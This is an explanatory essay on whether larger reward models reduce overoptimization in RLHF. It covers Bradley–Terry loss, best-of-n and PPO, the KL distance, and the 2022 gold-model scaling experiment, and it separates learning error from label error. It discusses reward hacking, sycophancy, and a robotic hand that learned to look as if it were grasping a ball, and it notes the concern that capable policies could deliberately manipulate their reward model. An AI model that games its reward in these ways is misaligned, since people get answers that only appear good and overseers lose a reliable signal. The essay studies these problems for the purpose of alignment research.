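# Do larger reward models reduce overoptimization, or only the part caused by limited capacity?

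## How reward models are trained and optimized against

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust a language model so that its answers score highly. If they push too hard for a high score, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. In experiments, this overoptimization has shrunk as the reward model and its training data grew, but why and how far it shrinks are less settled. A larger network can learn its training data more exactly, but it is unclear whether size also helps when people's choices were mistaken. The best-known experiments could not test this because their design counted every choice as correct.

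### Collecting comparisons

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts. This produced an initial policy, meaning the language model that generates the answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields a preference label, a record of which answer the labeller chose, so a ranking of four answers yields six labels.

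The researchers trained the reward model on these labels, then optimized the policy against it on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. In this last stage, the reward model scored the answers in place of the labellers.

The recipe follows earlier OpenAI work on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons. They trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their choices. Even careful judges of this fairly simple task disagreed on about a quarter of a sample of pairs. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

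### From comparisons to a score

Since judges disagree this often, a reward model does not predict a winner outright. It predicts a probability, and the standard way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual form in a few lines. Give every answer a hidden strength p, some positive number, and let the chance that answer A beats answer B be A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by A's strength. What remains is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

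P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, and researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. This model of preferences is a simplification, since it gives each answer one score regardless of who is judging.

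To build the network, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that returns a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's, and the push is proportional to the probability the model had given to the rejected answer being preferred. That probability is 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2.

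When labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest when the difference in reward equals the log odds of their choice. If three in four labellers choose A over B, the minimum is at σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, where A's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Stiennon and colleagues likewise describe their reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". The training target is how often labellers choose each answer, and the loss uses no other information about the answers.

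### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The trained reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for something else. Developers have two main ways to push answers towards a high proxy reward.

In best-of-n, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Increasing n increases the optimization pressure. The method is simple, but it uses a lot of compute at inference because the policy must generate n answers for each one a reader sees.

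Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. Both OpenAI projects used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Optimization pressure increases with the number of training steps, and the reward model provides no signal for when to stop.

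For this reason developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize for a prompt x and an answer y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the initial one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the current policy produces much more readily than the initial policy did loses some of its reward. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few favoured answers. It also keeps the answers from drifting too far from the kind that the reward model saw in training. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this type in 2026.

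### KL distance

The average of that logarithm over answers from the current policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance between the two policies. It is zero when both policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. It is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies can change its value. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, researchers estimate the KL distance by sampling answers and comparing the probabilities that the two policies assign to them.

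For best-of-n there is a formula, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Sort all the answers that the initial policy could give to a prompt by their proxy reward, and give each a rank u between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The highest of n samples falls at u with a density of n·u^(n−1), so best-of-n makes an answer at rank u that many times as likely as before. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor: log n, plus (n−1) times the average of log u. Among the answers that best-of-n selects, log u averages −1/n. Hence

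KL distance = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. On geometric average, best-of-10 makes the answers it selects about 4 times as likely as they were before selection, and best-of-1,000 makes them about 370 times as likely. The distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so larger distances soon require very many samples. Reaching 10 nats takes best-of-60,000.

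The formula does not depend on the reward model's quality. For the same n, good and poor reward models move the answers equally far from where they began, which makes it easier to compare the models under equal pressure.

The formula assumes that the same answer is never drawn more than once, which its early users left unstated. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the KL distance, not the exact value, as several earlier papers had claimed. Its counterexample is a policy with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most give the better answer every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so for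 n = 1,000 and answers no likelier than one in a billion, it is below 0.002 nats. Answers of a few sentences usually meet that condition easily, but one-word answers may not.

KL distance is a fair measure of optimization pressure within one method, but a poor one for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal proxy reward, labellers judged answers from the two methods to be about equally good, though PPO had moved the policy further.

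### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further optimizing a proxy reward lowers the reward it stands for. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. To make their example concrete, suppose that every answer in the training comparisons has between 50 and 200 words, and that labellers usually choose the longer answer because it is usually more complete. A reward model can fit these labels well by adding a little to the score for each extra word. Best-of-4 sampling against this reward model does some good, because it tends to pick the more complete answer. Under much stronger optimization, the answers might reach 600 words by repeating themselves. The proxy reward would keep rising with length, although the extra words no longer help readers. Gao and colleagues mention having seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

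Stiennon and colleagues found a similar bias in their reward model. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time.

They also observed overoptimization with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty strength, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Under light optimization, labellers increasingly liked the summaries. Under heavier optimization, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. The paper attributes this to the reward model's limited capacity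 and to its training on few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. More parameters and more data could plausibly ease all of these problems.

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn a high proxy reward even on new prompts, but it has become better at earning that reward rather than at the intended task.

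### Why experimenters replace people with a gold model

To find out how overoptimization depends on the size of the reward model, a researcher has to measure the true quality of answers for each reward model at each level of optimization pressure. This is very expensive with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues' training set alone took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Small differences in quality also take many comparisons to detect. Telling a preference rate of 52% from an even split, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons, and a study of ten reward models at ten levels of pressure would need a hundred such measurements.

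Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labelers by replacing them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this model's score as the true quality of an answer. A model used this way is called a gold model, and its score is the gold reward. It labels pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The researchers train smaller reward models on these labels, optimize against them, and then score the resulting answers with the gold model. The labels are almost free, and every answer has both a proxy reward from a smaller model and a gold reward.

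One of their examples shows why the gold reward has to be averaged over many prompts. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Using a small reward model, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a description of a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward changes erratically on a single prompt, and its smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

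In the riddle example, the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, though most people would call the sponge the right answer. Within the experiment that rating is correct, because the gold reward is the ground truth by definition.

There are, then, three things to keep apart:

- what people want from an answer when they are informed and not misled, which is the intended reward;
- what their preference labels record;
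- what the reward model learned from those labels, which is the proxy reward.

A reward model can fail to learn what its labels contain (learning error), and the labels themselves can differ from what people want (label error). Gao and colleagues use a gold model to define the correct labels, so their experiments measure overoptimization only relative to those labels. They call this the main limitation of their work, and their example of label error is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

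## The gap between reward model and labels, and the gap between labels and intent

A developer who wants a better reward model can train a larger network, collect more comparisons, or change how people make the comparisons. A reference point between the trained model and what people want helps show which problem each of these fixes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define one in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies why assistants trained on human preferences often agree with users' false beliefs. To isolate the effect of the labels, they assume they know exactly how often labellers prefer any answer to any other, and they fit a reward function of any form to those frequencies. The result is the population-optimal reward, which a reward model of unlimited flexibility would learn from unlimited labels of the same kind.

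### Splitting the error

A network of a given size can represent only some scoring functions. Call the one that would fit unlimited labels best the "best in class". Then, for any answer,

trained − intended = (trained − best in class) + (best in class − population-optimal) + (population-optimal − intended)

The equation holds because the intermediate rewards cancel. The three brackets are the estimation error, the approximation error and the label error, and the first two add up to the learning error.

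Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so the errors here are errors in those differences. The intended reward has to be on the same scale as the trained one, so the difference in intended reward between two answers is the log odds that informed judges would choose one over the other.

Suppose a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together. Answer A is confident and wrong, and answer B is correct but full of caveats. Most labellers can't check the pharmacology, and 70% of them choose A, while only 10% of informed judges would. The population-optimal reward therefore puts A ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.8, while the intended reward puts A behind by 2.2. Suppose also that the best small network gives A a lead of only 0.3, and the small network the developer trained gives A a lead of 0.5. The estimation error is then +0.2, the approximation error −0.5 and the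 label error +3.0, for a total of +2.7 in A's favour. A huge network with unlimited data would remove the first two errors and match the labels perfectly, but it would raise A's lead from 0.5 to 0.8, which is further from the intended reward.

### What size and data can shrink

Estimation error arises because the reward model is trained on a finite sample of choices, some of which went the less common way by chance. More labels reduce this error. Random label noise does most of its harm by increasing it. If one labeller in ten picks an answer by tossing a coin, a 75% preference appears as 72.5% in the labels, which weakens the signal but leaves the same answer ahead. These random picks can reverse a close comparison when there are few labels, but rarely do when there are many.

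*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the estimation error of a reward model used on the same kind of prompts and answers it was trained on. Such bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many labels. They also typically loosen as the network becomes more flexible, because a flexible network can more easily fit chance patterns in the data. In principle, a larger network could therefore have more estimation error on the same data, although the larger reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments generally did better.

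Increasing a reward model's size most directly addresses approximation error, the error that remains even with the best function the network can represent. A small network may be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely fluent one. More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because they don't expand the set of functions the network can represent, whereas making it larger does.

Both remedies work best on answers like those in the training comparisons, and optimization moves the policy away from them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that the optimized policy may concentrate on answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, where accurate predictions on the old answers don't guarantee accurate ones. This poor coverage adds to the learning error if we define the population-optimal reward for an unseen answer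 by what labellers would have chosen if asked. Labelling answers from the optimized policy reduces this error much more than labelling more of the old kind, which helps little. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* offers a cheaper partial remedy, importance weighting, which counts a training comparison more heavily when the current policy is more likely to produce its answers. Reweighting can't help with answers that have no counterpart in the data.

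A larger reward model or more labels will not reduce the label error. This error is the difference between the population-optimal reward and the intended reward, and neither depends on the network or the number of labels. The label error may also be large even when people's lapses in judgement are small. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies the related problem of inferring a reward from people's demonstrations using an assumed model of how people behave. It proves that an arbitrarily small mistake in the assumed model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Under additional assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the mistake, and in the paper's experiments it fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. These results are for demonstrations, and I expect comparisons to behave similarly only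 where the same assumptions hold.

Gao and colleagues' gold-model design sets label error to zero, so it does not capture the mismatch between labels and human intent, which they name as a second source of overoptimization. They say this mismatch ranges from ordinary problems, such as labellers choosing answers that only appear to match their intent, to philosophical difficulties about what people's preferences are. They mention recursive reward modelling as one way to reduce it. This method changes the labels by having people judge answers with the help of AI systems trained in earlier rounds of the same process. They add that it has theoretical limitations of its own.

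### Errors count where optimization leads

The errors add up for a single answer, but their effects on an optimized policy don't simply add. The effect on the policy depends on the error on the answers that optimization selects. Liu and colleagues make this point by comparing a reward model's average error with the quality lost at the highest-scoring answer. The average can be tiny while the loss is large.

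For best-of-n the effect has an exact formula. It starts from the factor n·u^(n−1) by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at rank u, the same factor that gives its KL distance. Shapira and colleagues use this to show how selection shifts the average of any property g of the answers:

average after selection − average before = n × Cov(g, u^(n−1))

where Cov is the covariance over answers from the initial policy. Their g is agreement with a false belief, but g can equally be the reward model's error. With n = 100, about 63% of the selected answers come from the top 1% by proxy reward, and over 99% come from the top 5%. Errors that stay among the lower 95% of answers hardly matter, however many there are. Errors near the top matter a great deal, and overrated answers tend to be near the top because overrating is one way to get there.

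A reward model's low average error can hide the errors that matter under optimization. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an upper bound on the value a policy loses by optimizing a flawed reward model, provided the policy is flexible enough to follow the reward. The bound is the reward model's worst error over all pairs of answers. The actual loss may be much smaller, but no bound of this kind follows from the average error alone. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models that judge robots from images, reports a practical case in which optimization amplified the subset of cases where the reward model was weak, and the usual evaluation masked that weakness.

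Learning error can also hide label error, as it did in the drug example. Shapira and colleagues have an inequality that shows how much it can hide. Compare answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it. Let B be the average log odds with which labellers prefer the endorsing answer. Let ε be the average gap between the labellers' true preference rates and the rates that the reward model implies, and suppose that all these rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

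average lead of endorsing answers ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Suppose δ = 0.1 and B = 0.4, roughly a 60–40 preference for endorsement. If the reward model's rates are off by 4 percentage points on average, the right-hand side is slightly negative, and the reward model may not favour endorsement at all. If they are off by 1 point, endorsing answers must lead by at least 0.29. Shapira and colleagues state the result for reward models with unlimited data and flexibility, where ε comes from preferences that no single score per answer can reproduce. But the inequality depends only on how steep the log-odds function is, so it also holds for an ordinary trained reward model whose rates stay within the limits. The better such a model fits its labels, the more certain it is to have learned their bias.

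The errors can also reinforce each other. A small network may detect a superficial feature, such as a confident tone, more easily than sound reasoning. If labellers already overvalue confidence, the network's reliance on tone makes their mistake worse. A larger network that also detects the reasoning would partly correct this.

### A worked example

A toy model illustrates the two gaps. Each answer has two independent properties, its substance X and the confidence of its tone S, which both follow a standard normal distribution. Fully informed people dislike unearned confidence, so the intended reward is X − cS. Labellers are impressed by it, so their labels follow X + bS. The trained reward model learns X + bS plus random noise of variance v, which represents learning error and shrinks as the reward model and its data grow. The label error, which is the difference between the coefficients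 +b and −c, does not change with scale.

The proxy reward has variance 1 + b² + v, and its covariance with the intended reward is 1 − bc. All the quantities are normal, so each extra unit of proxy reward brings (1 − bc) / (1 + b² + v) extra units of intended reward on average. The highest of 100 draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying these gives

gain in intended reward = 2.51 × (1 − bc) / √(1 + b² + v)

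| Noise variance v | Labels ignore tone (b = 0, c = 1) | Mild bias (b = 0.5, c = 1) | Strong bias (b = 1, c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.70 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.84 | −1.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.95 | −1.59 |
| 0 | 2.51 | 1.12 | −1.77 |

With the mild bias, scaling up the reward model raises the gain from 0.84 at v = 1 to 1.12 when the noise is gone. Selecting on the intended reward would gain 3.55, so removing all the learning error recovers only about a tenth of the shortfall. Correcting the labels to follow X − S would raise the gain to 2.90, even with the noise at v = 1.

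With the strong bias, a larger reward model does more harm. Best-of-100 makes answers worse at every noise level, and it makes them worst when the reward model matches the labels exactly, because noise limits the damage by making selection partly random. A more exact copy of the labels improves answers only when the product bc is below 1, since above 1 the labels on balance reward worse answers.

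*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses a closely related model for policies that maximize reward with a KL penalty. The learned reward is α times true quality plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature that the preference data favor. As the penalty weakens, the spurious part can come to dominate which answers the policy gives. The spurious feature does no direct harm in that model, but harm can arise when it is correlated with quality in the preference data and the correlation fails in use. Gans gives a case in which optimization lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

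The worked example can't show the most familiar sign of overoptimization, a rise followed by a fall, because everything in it is linear, so stronger selection either always helps or always hurts. Gao and colleagues found a similar limit in a toy model where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normal with equal variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy reward and never falls. Their measured gold reward did fall, so they concluded that this kind of noise couldn't fully explain their results. They attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training range.

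Even without noise in the reward model, stronger optimization can first raise the intended reward and then lower it. Suppose the reward model scores answers by X + S, while the intended reward is X + S − S², so more of S helps only up to a point. Best-of-10 then gains 1.3, best-of-100 gains 0.8, and best-of-1,000 loses 0.2. The same curve could come from a learning error or a label error. If labellers would have marked down the extreme answers but never saw any, the reward model has made a learning error that the right comparisons would fix. If labellers keep rewarding S however extreme it gets, the error is in the labels.

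The example also assumes that scale reduces v and leaves b unchanged, but a real network's mistakes are not pure noise and may change b as well.

### Two opposed claims about scale

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward diverged less from the gold reward when the reward model was larger. One interpretation is that RLHF is a safety method that improves with computing power, because larger reward models trained on more data should be more robust and less prone to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the quality they are supposed to indicate. This is well supported as a claim about learning error, but as a claim about what people want, it also assumes that the labels are good enough for a closer copy of them to be an improvement. An experiment with a gold model cannot establish that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cautions more generally that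 greater reasoning capacity in an evaluator does not necessarily make it more robust to overoptimization.

By contrast, Ball (2025) argues in *CAPE* that preference-based training has a "structural" ceiling, because annotators disagree on 30–50% of subtle comparisons and more compute amplifies this noise. On this account, larger reward models only measure the disagreement more precisely. Ball, of the company Superficial Labs, proposes that developers instead write their requirements as executable rules and train the policy to satisfy them.

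Ball is right that a larger reward model measures labellers' preferences more precisely but doesn't change them. But disagreement among labellers is a weaker obstacle than the argument needs. If labellers choose independently and a share p of them prefers answer A, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A 30% disagreement rate therefore means a split of about 82 to 18, and a 48% rate means 60 to 40. Even at 60 to 40, a majority of 101 labels picks the less popular answer only about 2% of the time. So unless the split is even, collecting more labels helps show which answer most people prefer. Experiments with artificial noise also suggest this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold model, and a single formula fitted the results well across model sizes and levels of preference noise.

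Systematic bias in the labels limits what larger reward models can achieve, but Ball's argument doesn't separate it from disagreement. Labellers who split 60 to 40 disagree at the same rate whether the majority prefers the better or the worse answer. A larger reward model helps if the majority prefers the better answer and hurts if it prefers the worse one.

Ball's experiments don't separate the two either. In one of them, a preference-trained model stopped improving at a violation rate of about 10%, while the model trained on executable rules kept improving. The first model was trained with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the labels without a reward model, so the plateau gives no information about reward model size. The violations were also breaches of explicit rules, which the other method trains on directly.

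The agreement study in the same paper is more useful because it varies how specific the question is. Five annotators judged 500 outputs. When the question was as open as "Is this good medical advice?", they agreed 63% of the time. When it named the criteria, such as whether the answer recommended only approved drugs and flagged contraindications, they agreed 85% of the time. When they ran an explicit rule and reported the verdict, they agreed 99% of the time. Clearer questions make labels more consistent, but whether the labels are also more correct depends on the criteria, since annotators who share a misconception will also agree.

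## The 2022 experiment on reward model size

The finding that optimizing against a larger reward model does less damage comes mainly from one experiment, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2022. A gold model supplied the labels, so the results concern only learning error.

### Design

Gao and colleagues began with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy trained to imitate InstructGPT's human-written example answers. The policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair answering the same prompt, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers trained reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and held back 10,000 to measure how well each model predicted labels it had not seen. The reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers excluded two smaller ones because they barely beat chance and did not fit the trend.

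The researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, however small the difference. They had also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, which is closer to how people choose, but the results were noisier. With deterministic labels, the logistic loss is lowest when the preferred answer leads by an infinite margin, so a flexible reward model learns the right order but exaggerates the gaps. After the runs, the researchers corrected for this by rescaling each reward model's scores to fit labels that reflected the gold model's confidence. They also shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold reward of 1 is therefore a gain of one standard deviation over the initial policy's average answer. These adjustments don't change which answer best-of-n selects,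 because they preserve the order of the answers.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty, except in one set of runs that tested the penalty. For best-of-n, they went up to n = 1,000 and later to 60,000. Repeating best-of-1,000 often enough to get a reliable average would take a huge number of samples, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from earlier that year, explains a cheaper way. Draw a single pool of N answers and sort it by proxy reward. The answer at rank i, counting from the worst, wins a random subset of size n whenever the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of that is

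C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each answer's gold reward by this probability gives the average result of best-of-n. With four answers and n = 2, the weights from best to worst are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same four answers also give the results for n = 1, 3 and 4, so one pool yields the whole curve.

The choice of 60,000 corresponds to a KL distance of about 10 nats. According to the same post, OpenAI's reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization had typically reached roughly that distance before the true objective began to fall.

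### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula linking the gold reward to the KL distance. They worked with its square root, d = √KL, and found that these two formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each reward model.

The square root comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which observed that reward rose almost linearly with √KL during training. The paper's explanation is that reward is proportional to √KL while the change in the policy is small. KL distance is zero when the policy hasn't changed and can't be negative, so it grows with the square of a small change. Reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because the initial policy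 hasn't been optimized for reward and there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that, when gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL distance of K can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. In Gao and colleagues' units that is 1.41d, so a perfect reward model would give a straight line with a slope of at most 1.41. A real reward model falls below that line, and the β term widens the gap as d grows.

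The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the curve's height is α²/4β. The curve returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than those of the initial policy. The table uses invented values, with α fixed at 0.8, to show how a smaller β moves the peak.

| β (invented) | Peak at d | Peak in nats | n at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at n = 60,000 |
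|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | about 150 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 7.1 | about 3,300 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 16.0 | about 24 million | 1.60 | 1.53 |

Halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL distance at which it occurs. In the bottom row, the peak lies far beyond any n that an experimenter could practically use, so the measured curve would only rise. If a measured curve has no visible peak, the experiment may just not have optimized far enough to reach it.

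The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted peaks gives the maximum gold reward as α/2β in both the 2022 paper and the 2023 published version. By the algebra above, α/2β is the distance at which the peak occurs, not its height. For the top row of the table, α/2β is 2.0, while the peak height is 0.80.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where α − β − β log d = 0, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is βd. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β can move it a lot. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d² = 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there to 1.79.

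The two laws use α for different quantities. In the best-of-n law, α is the slope at the start. In the reinforcement learning law, it is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d is zero. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at the start, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge can't be right, and at distances below 1 it gives a higher reward for a larger β. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at the start, but it extrapolated substantially worse. A power of d in place of the logarithm fitted best when the power was small, which makes it behave much like a logarithm.

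The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than the evidence for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested its predictions by extending the experiment to 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, as they state in the 2023 version, so they could only fit its constants on the low-KL part of each curve and check how well the rest followed. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line predicts it poorly.

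### How the curves changed with size

With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both optimization methods. The trends were approximately logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters changed a coefficient by about the same amount, and the experiment covers three such increases. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every reward model and vary only β. In that law, α is the gold reward at d = 1, so the fitted curves all pass through one point at 1 nat and then spread apart, with the larger reward models on top.

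This is the result that people usually cite. It let the researchers predict, from a reward model's size, how high the gold reward would get and how much optimization that would take. But the gold reward still rose and then fell, and the fitted law has a peak wherever β is above zero. If β kept declining logarithmically with size, it would eventually reach zero and the peak would vanish. However, the largest reward model in the experiment had 3 billion parameters, and the trend might flatten before β reaches zero.

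Comparing the two methods by KL distance exaggerates their differences, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL distance. Each training step changes the policy from the previous step, and without a penalty the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may be unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods were much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

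### Data

The researchers fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and trained it on different numbers of comparisons. For best-of-n, they also ran every combination of model size and data size. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β varied less regularly with data size than with model size, and the paper gives no formula for how they depend on the amount of data.

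Reward models of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers suspected that small datasets might give too few training steps, so they trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over. This only lowered the validation loss, which is the average loss on held-out labels, from 0.686 to 0.684, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. A well-calibrated model that was equally sure about every pair would have to be right about 56% of the time for a loss of 0.686, 57% for 0.684 and 64% for 0.655.

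Above the threshold, all the reward models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger models did not need much less data to pass the threshold. The 2022 paper adds that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be a quirk of the setup. The labels also contained no random noise, unlike human labels, so a reward model trained on human labels would probably need more of them to do as well.

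Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and called the result "some weak evidence" in favour. If the hypothesis holds, a developer can choose whichever is cheaper and use validation loss to track progress. But validation loss is an average over ordinary answers from the initial policy, while optimization selects unusual ones. A developer with human labels would also be measuring the loss against those labels, so it would fall as the reward model got better at copying the labels' biases.

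### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy is better at exploiting a reward model's mistakes. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. As expected, the larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. But both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy also had a lower KL distance after the same number of training steps.

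The paper suggests a possible reason. One can view RLHF as updating a prior belief, where the initial policy is the prior and the reward model supplies the evidence. A larger policy may then just be a better prior that imitates human-written answers more closely, without optimizing harder against the reward model.

Two policy sizes are thin evidence. In a post announcing the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, first author leogao called the evidence "very preliminary" and limited it to the scales they had tested. In the 2022 paper, the researchers also warned against extrapolating to policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and expected that the fitted laws might break down for models that could.

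The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of different strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training earlier. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them.

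The researchers trust this result less than their other results. In a reply under the forum post, one of them said it was sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in a single update, which indirectly slows its drift from the initial policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers say in the paper that they don't know why.

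### Noise and unfamiliar answers

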